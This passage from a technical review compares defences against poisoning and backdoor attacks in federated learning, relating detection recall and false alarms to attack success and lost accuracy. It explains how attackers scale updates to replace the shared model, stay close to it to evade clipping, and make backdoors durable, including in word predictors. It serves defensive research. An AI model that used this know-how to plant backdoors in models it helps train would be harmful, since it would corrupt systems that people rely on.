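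LBFL flagged even more updates, 80.8%, when nobody attacked, so most of its rejections were not a response to poisoning. Uneven data is a likely cause, because a validator measures accuracy on its own mix of classes, and an honest model trained on a different mix will often score poorly on it. A LIE update is close to the average of all honest updates, so it may score better.

These figures come from a lenient version of LBFL. With the published settings, both LBFL and VBFL rejected almost every honest update after the warm-up, and training stalled, so Abed and colleagues loosened the settings of both for the non-IID tests.

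### Accuracy lost in the same runs

Abed and colleagues average main-task accuracy over the last ten rounds. The damage from untargeted poisoning is the same method's accuracy without an attack minus this average, in percentage points.

This number cannot be compared directly with a backdoor's success rate, which is measured on triggered images instead of ordinary ones. The scales also differ, because a model that starts at 77.6% accuracy cannot lose more than 77.6 points, and a model reduced to guessing among nine equally common classes would still score about 11%.

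| Attack | No defence | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.57% | 77.59% | 76.94% | 70.98% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.65% | 76.81% | 76.68% | 71.15% |
| Sign flipping | 67.94% | 77.21% | 75.74% | 69.96% |
| Min-Max | 75.55% | 76.25% | 74.45% | 70.14% |
| Fang | 76.76% | 76.37% | 76.33% | 70.66% |
| LIE | 77.02% | 76.74% | 76.63% | 72.89% |

*Main-task accuracy on non-IID data, from Abed and colleagues (2026).*

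The poisoned updates that PoCQ missed did little damage. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points under LIE, where PoCQ caught no poisoned updates, and by 1.3 points under Min-Max, where it missed 95% of them. These losses were small mainly because the attacks were weak. Without a defense, the model lost only 0.6 points under LIE and 2.0 under Min-Max. PoCQ helped most clearly against sign flipping, where it kept accuracy nine points above the undefended model's.

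LBFL lowered accuracy more than most of the attacks did. Without any attackers, its model was 6.6 points less accurate than the undefended one, and it was also less accurate under every attack except sign flipping. Comparing LBFL's accuracy under attack only with its own attack-free accuracy would hide this loss.

Small differences in the table may be chance, since Abed and colleagues seem to have run each attack only once. They also tested weaker and stronger Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.0005, PoCQ caught 2% of malicious updates and accuracy was 74.65%. At 0.008, it caught all of them and accuracy was 77.15%. They conclude that noise too weak to detect does little harm. But accuracy with the weakest noise was nearly three points below the attack-free result, a larger loss than PoCQ had under LIE or Min-Max. Either the undetected noise did some harm or accuracy varies by a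 few points between runs.

Detection rose abruptly between these extremes, from 13% at 0.002 to 93% at 0.004, because of the length test. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the update, so adding noise x times as long as the update increases the update's length by a factor of √(1 + x²). This factor reaches 2.5 only when the noise is about 2.3 times as long as the update.

Attackers that PoCQ missed did more damage when they made up a larger share of the peers. In one test, six peers cast false votes and another four used Fang. PoCQ removed the six but also suspended four honest peers, so the four Fang attackers made up 40% of the active peers. Accuracy fell to 67.72%, although losing the honest peers' data may have caused part of the drop.

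PoCQ's tests also need an honest majority. With eight sign-flipping peers out of 20, accuracy was 77.6%. With ten, the attackers could shift the median to their side, PoCQ flagged 96% of honest updates, and accuracy fell to 13.2%. VBFL and LBFL also failed with ten attackers. Even 11 attackers adding Gaussian noise did not cause a similar drop, because their random changes did not point in a common direction.

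### EnCAgg and the damage LIE can do elsewhere

LIE can do far more damage than it did on PathMNIST. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) introduced the attack in *A Little Is Enough* and reported that it could reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50% with 20% malicious participants, the same share as in the PoCQ tests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent test in *EnCAgg*, which presents a defence for a central server against attackers that behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others.

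EnCAgg assumes that the server knows at least two honest clients. It reduces the updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most and clusters them with DBSCAN, using distances between known honest clients to set the radius. It then keeps the cluster that contains known honest clients or lies closest to them. This could exclude honest clients with unusual data, so a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the cluster. The server then clusters again, and the artificial points can link outlying honest updates to the cluster. The server discards these points before averaging.

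Zhang, Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not recall or precision, so it is unclear how many malicious updates EnCAgg caught. Without a defence, and with up to 10% of updates malicious in any round, LIE reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.03% to 37.07%, and Min-Max reduced it to 43.29%. With EnCAgg, accuracy was 81.01% under LIE and 80.58% under Min-Max. It stayed above 80% even when 60% of clients were malicious, because EnCAgg relies on the known honest clients instead of a majority.

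On MNIST, the same 10% LIE attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only two points, compared with 45 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model was deeper, and the server combined updates 5,000 times during its training, compared with 500 times on MNIST and 50 in the PoCQ tests. Small changes in a consistent direction had many more rounds to add up, which may explain part of the difference.

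## How missed updates turn into attack success

Recall does not reliably predict how often a backdoor works in the final model. Some defences missed every malicious update and still ended with 0% attack success, while others caught nine in ten and left the backdoor working on most triggered images. *G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that groups similar clients and also weakens backdoors already in the shared model, and compares it with FLAME and DeepSight. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor worked on 96.2% of triggered images without a defence. DeepSight caught 90.1% of malicious updates, and attack success was 73.0%. FLAME caught only 53.2%, but attack success was lower, at 42.3%. By the share formula, malicious updates made up about 3% of the updates that DeepSight accepted and 20% of those that FLAME accepted.

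The table compares these and other results from Yu and colleagues with cases from the earlier sections.

| Case | Tested by | Recall | Precision (P) or false positive rate (F) | Attack success (without a defence) | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Low recall, high attack success* | | | | | |
| FLAME, CIFAR-10, attacker trains in small steps | Li and Dai | 0% | F 44.2% | 83.0% (66.8%) | False alarms raised the attacker's share |
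| FLAME, EMNIST | Li and Dai | 41.0% | F 39.6% | 97.6% (91.8%) | Filtering hardly changed the attacker's share |
| DeepSight, CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | Dao and colleagues | 10.4% | P 6.7% | 68.2% (58.2%) | Honest data was as narrow as poisoned data |
| *High recall, high attack success* | | | | | |
| DeepSight, MNIST | Yu and colleagues | 97.5% | P 97.9% | 98.9% (98.2%) | Possibly a few rounds with mostly malicious clients |
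| DeepSight, CIFAR-10 | Yu and colleagues | 90.1% | P 85.1% | 73.0% (96.2%) | Possibly the same |
| BackdoorIndicator, CIFAR-10, even data, large steps | Li and Dai | 89.6% | F 18.6% | 56.2% (90.1%) | Misses added up over 250 rounds |
| FLTrust, Tiny-ImageNet, scaled updates | Dou and colleagues | 87% | F 26% | 65% (not reported) | Unclear; the misses may have been concentrated |
| *Low or moderate recall, low attack success* | | | | | |
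| DeepSight, CIFAR-10, 2022 | Rieger and colleagues | 0% | F 0% | 0% (100%) | Clipping and separate averages for each cluster |
| FLAME, network traffic, varied poisoning | Nguyen and colleagues | 0% | F 67% | 0% (100% with the filter alone) | Clipping and noise |
| BackdoorIndicator, Chameleon with rare inputs | Li and Dai | 28.0% | F 27.5% | 11.8% (40.6%) | Weak attack on a model that was still changing |
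| G2uardFL, CIFAR-10 | Yu and colleagues | 67.6% | P 93.3% | 10.6% (96.2%) | The server also removes planted backdoors |
| PoCQ, LIE attack | Abed and colleagues | 0% | F 0.1% | 0.9 points of accuracy lost (0.6) | Weak untargeted attack |
| FLDetector, STL-10, mixed attack | Dou and colleagues | 0% | F 0% | 6% (not reported) | Unknown; possibly an error in the results |

*The figures from Dou and colleagues use the corrected error rates.*

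### Rounds with mostly malicious clients

DeepSight missed only one malicious update in 40 on MNIST, yet the backdoor worked almost every time, the most extreme result in the table. How the server chose clients may explain this. Yu and colleagues made 50 of 200 clients malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random in each round. The average round had 2.5 malicious clients, but about 1.7% of rounds would have had six or more, a majority. That is roughly 10 rounds in 600, the maximum length of their runs.

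In those rounds, a detector that treats the majority as benign can accept the malicious group. Yu and colleagues explain FLAME's poor protection this way, and the same explanation could apply to DeepSight. The attacker can also raise the median update length in such a round, which loosens the clipping limit. A detector that made no mistakes in the other 590 rounds but accepted every malicious update in these ten would have a recall of about 96%.

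G2uardFL therefore also uses clients' past behaviour. It describes each client using summary statistics of its model and update, and a small neural network groups similar clients. The server then scores each group by its size and its members' record in earlier rounds, so it does not automatically trust a malicious group just because it is the largest. Finally, the server moves the shared model slightly away from the average of the group it considers most malicious, which weakens backdoors from earlier rounds.

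This last step makes detection harder. G2uardFL's recall on CIFAR-10 was 67.6% with it and 97.6% without it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the correction makes malicious models more similar to honest ones.

DeepSight's results may have a simpler explanation. Yu and colleagues measured attack success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the 3DFed attack, but they don't say under which attack they measured recall. Dao and colleagues found that the published 3DFed code implements DeepSight incorrectly. If Yu and colleagues used that code or measured recall under a different attack, DeepSight may have caught far fewer updates in the runs where the backdoor worked.

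### Misses add up over rounds

Suppose one malicious update arrives in each of 100 rounds and the detector's errors are independent. With a recall of 90%, an average of ten updates get through, and the chance of catching all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Even with a recall of 99%, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A 50% chance of catching every malicious update over 300 rounds would require a recall of 99.77%.

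In practice, detection errors are often correlated across rounds, because a detector tends to classify an attacker's updates the same way each time if they are similar. In one experiment by Li and Dai, FLAME missed every malicious update at one learning rate and caught every one at another. Misses can therefore come in long runs even when average recall is high.

A few misses may not be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested word prediction with clipping and ten clients per round, one of them malicious in each attacked round. The standard attack needed 40 attacked rounds to reach 100% success with every trigger they tried. A detector with 90% recall would spread those 40 accepted updates over about 400 attacked rounds, giving the backdoor time to fade between them. The protection depends on how strong each accepted update is and how fast the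 backdoor fades.

### One update can outweigh the rest

Recall counts every missed update equally, but one scaled update can replace the whole shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Their server calculates

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / N) · Σᵢ Δᵢ

where N is the total number of participants, including those not selected in the round, and η is the server's learning rate. Suppose the attacker wants the next shared model to be X. When the model is close to convergence, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and solve for its own update:

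Δ = (N / η) · (X − wₜ)

In the 2018 CIFAR-10 tests, N was 100 and η was 1, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. If a server takes a plain average of 10 updates, η/N is 1/10 and the factor is only 10.

In these tests, a single accepted update, if scaled, immediately raised attack success to almost 100%. An attacker who only poisoned its training data failed to plant the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who scaled its updates and controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% and did not scale.

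Clipping changes this arithmetic. If the server allows a maximum length S, the attacker can multiply its update by at most

γ = S / ‖X − wₜ‖

If we ignore the honest updates, averaging k updates moves the model γ/k of the way to X. Suppose S is 1, k is 10 and X is at distance 1. The attacker cannot scale up its update, so the model moves a tenth of the way. If the attacker finds a backdoored model at distance 0.25, it can multiply its update by four and move the model 40% of the way. This gives attackers a reason besides avoiding detection to train models that stay close to the shared one.

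Clipping limits how far the attacker can move the model in each round but not how many rounds the attacker has. With steps of 0.1, the attacker could move the model a distance of 1 in ten rounds if honest training did not pull it back. False alarms speed this up by enlarging each step, which grows from 0.1 to 0.17 if the server rejects four honest updates out of ten.

Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a stronger attacker. Tests by Dao and colleagues also suggest that slow, unscaled attacks are the greater problem for a server that clips updates.

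### Backdoors fade at different speeds

After an attack stops, honest training may erase the backdoor. Zhang, Panda and colleagues explain this with a backdoor that works only while a single parameter stays high. If honest clients also use that parameter, any of their updates may lower it, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive with each round. The backdoor can last much longer if honest training rarely changes the parameter.

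"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" measures a backdoor's lifespan as how long after the attack it still works on more than half of triggered inputs. In a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, the standard backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached 0% after 24. Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, kept the rate above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The server clipped updates in both tests.

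How long a backdoor lasts also depends on its trigger. In the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and each client changed only those for words in its own data. Other clients' updates could therefore leave a backdoor with a rare trigger sentence almost unchanged. A backdoor that used the common phrase "like driving" faded faster, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

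A backdoor doesn't always fade steadily. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell after the malicious update, then rose again without another attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that honest clients first moved the model away from the attacker's solution, but later training often led back to a model that contained the backdoor. A test soon after the attack could therefore underestimate the danger.

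A backdoor's lifespan determines how often the detector must miss a malicious update for the backdoor to keep working. If one malicious update arrives per round, a detector with 90% recall misses one every ten rounds on average. A backdoor that lasts 67 rounds would be reinforced several times before it faded, while one that lasts 11 would be reinforced about once. But a durable attack does not always succeed, as SafeFL-ML's results against Neurotoxin showed.

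### Less poison can leave attack success almost unchanged

Attack success saturates as the backdoor gets stronger, because an image classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Once a trigger makes the attacker's class score highest, strengthening the backdoor does not change the output, and weakening it somewhat may not change it either.

In Li and Dai's experiments on undefended models, raising the number of malicious clients from two to six out of ten increased attack success only from 88.4% to 91.3%. Each attack ended after 360 malicious updates. A filter that cut the number of malicious clients from six back to two would have had almost no visible benefit.

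A simple model shows how gain, fading and saturation work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not predict any particular experiment. Let s be the strength of the backdoor and aₜ the number of malicious updates that the server accepts in round t:

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d) · sₜ + g · aₜ

attack success = s² / (1 + s²)

Each accepted malicious update adds g to the strength, and honest training removes a fraction d of it each round. Attack success is 50% at a strength of 1, 90% at 3 and 99% at 10. If one malicious update arrives per round and the detector's misses are evenly spread, the strength settles at about g × miss rate / d. With g = 0.3, this gives the following attack success rates.

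| Fading per round (d) | No detection | 50% recall | 90% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 69% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 1% |

Halving the number of accepted updates lowers attack success by 30 percentage points in the top row but by only 3 in the bottom row. A recall of 90% gives good protection against a backdoor that fades by 10% per round, but not against one that fades by 3%. After a long undetected attack, attack success would drop below 50% in 11 rounds for the first backdoor and 76 for the second, close to the lifespans that Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured.

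Attack success also depends on when the misses occur, even if recall stays the same. Suppose the server misses ten malicious updates in 100 rounds, for a recall of 90%, and the backdoor fades by 10% per round. If all ten misses come at the start, attack success at the end is practically zero. If they come in the last ten rounds, it is 79%. If there is one miss every ten rounds, attack success varies between about 3% and 18%.

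The other mechanisms change g. If the attacker scales its update so that g is 3, one miss gives 90% attack success. If clipping reduces g to 0.3, the same miss gives 8%. False alarms also raise g. Rejecting four honest updates out of ten raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. With 10% fading, an attack that the detector always misses then ends at 96% success instead of 90%.

### When missed updates do no harm

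Missed updates are least dangerous when each one moves the model only a little and honest training soon reverses the change. A large number of honest updates helps keep each change small, as does clipping if the attack depends on scaling. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that ordinary data poisoning became much less effective as more clients took part in each round, but model replacement did not, because the attacker can scale up its update to compensate.

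Fast forgetting is more likely early in training, when the model is still changing quickly. Averaged over Li and Dai's 16 combinations of training method and backdoor, undefended attack success was 55% when the attack began in round 400, 63% when it began in round 800 and 72% when it began in round 1,200. A lone attacker who takes part only occasionally is also at a disadvantage, because the backdoor may fade before the server selects that attacker again.

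Some attacks do little harm even without a defence. In the simplest attack Yu and colleagues tested, malicious clients trained normally on poisoned data and did not scale their updates. The server accepted all of them, but the backdoor worked on only 17.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. In the same setting, however, it worked on 99.0% of triggered tweets in a sentiment classifier and on every triggered sentence in a word predictor. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to honest clients' text, which rarely contains anything like the trigger sentences and so does little to overwrite the backdoor.

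The same applies to untargeted poisoning. LIE did little harm in the PoCQ tests but far more to the undefended CIFAR-10 model in the EnCAgg tests. A defence that relies on missed updates being harmless therefore needs testing on the task and attack it will face.

### Is attack success the only measure that matters?

A backdoor harms the people who use the final model, whatever the detector's recall was, which is a good reason to judge defences by attack success, or by lost accuracy when the poisoning is untargeted. For example, the step in G2uardFL that removes planted backdoors also lowered recall by 30 points on CIFAR-10. Anyone comparing G2uardFL with and without that step by recall alone would choose the version without it.

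But attack success does not show which part of a defence worked, so it can be hard to tell whether the result will hold elsewhere. For example, DeepSight's filter contributed nothing to its 0% attack success on CIFAR-10 in 2022, so an operator who kept only the filter would have had no protection against that attack.

Detection rates are also informative about attack success when the rest of the set-up stays the same. Across Li and Dai's 48 CIFAR-10 settings, attack success against BackdoorIndicator averaged 7% in the eight settings where recall was at least 90%, and 23% in the nine where it was below 60%. Weaker attacks don't explain the difference, because undefended attack success was higher in the high-recall group, at 64% compared with 53%. Type of backdoor and starting round varied between the groups, so recall may not account for the whole gap.

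Comparing recall across different datasets or defences is much less useful, because the effect of each accepted update also changes. Attack success cannot replace the false positive rate, because it does not show whether the server reached that rate of attack success by excluding honest clients.

### What researchers should report

Averages over a whole run don't show what happened in each round. For each round, researchers should report how many malicious clients took part, how many of their updates the server accepted and how many honest updates it rejected. They should also report attack success after each round, which would show whether the backdoor appeared suddenly or built up slowly. These records could explain FLTrust's result on Tiny-ImageNet and show whether DeepSight failed in rounds with a malicious majority.

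Evaluations should keep measuring attack success after the attack ends. Li and Dai measure it when the attacker stops, which shows how well the model has learned the backdoor but not how long the backdoor will last. The lifespan measure of Zhang, Panda and colleagues does show this, if training continues long enough to detect a backdoor that fades and then returns.

Researchers should also measure attack success for the same attack without a defence and for a model that nobody has attacked. Yu and colleagues report both. Their unattacked models assigned 9.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 19.8% of triggered tweets to the attacker's target, so G2uardFL's 10.6% on CIFAR-10 is close to the best possible result. The tests by Dou and colleagues don't include the attack without a defence, which makes it hard to tell a good defence from a weak attack. If a defence combines several steps, its developers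 should also test the filter alone and the other steps without it.

Finally, researchers should repeat each experiment and report the individual runs. Suppose again that recall is 99% over 100 rounds with one malicious update each. The detector would miss no malicious updates in about 37% of runs, exactly one in another 37%, and two or more in 26%. If a single scaled update can plant a lasting backdoor, attack success would be near zero in the runs with no misses and near 100% in the rest. The average would be about 63%, but no individual run would be close to that.

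Recall can vary widely between repeated runs. When Li and Dai repeated a BackdoorIndicator test five times with 200 indicator images, mean recall was 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. A ten-point difference between two detectors, each tested once, could easily be due to chance.
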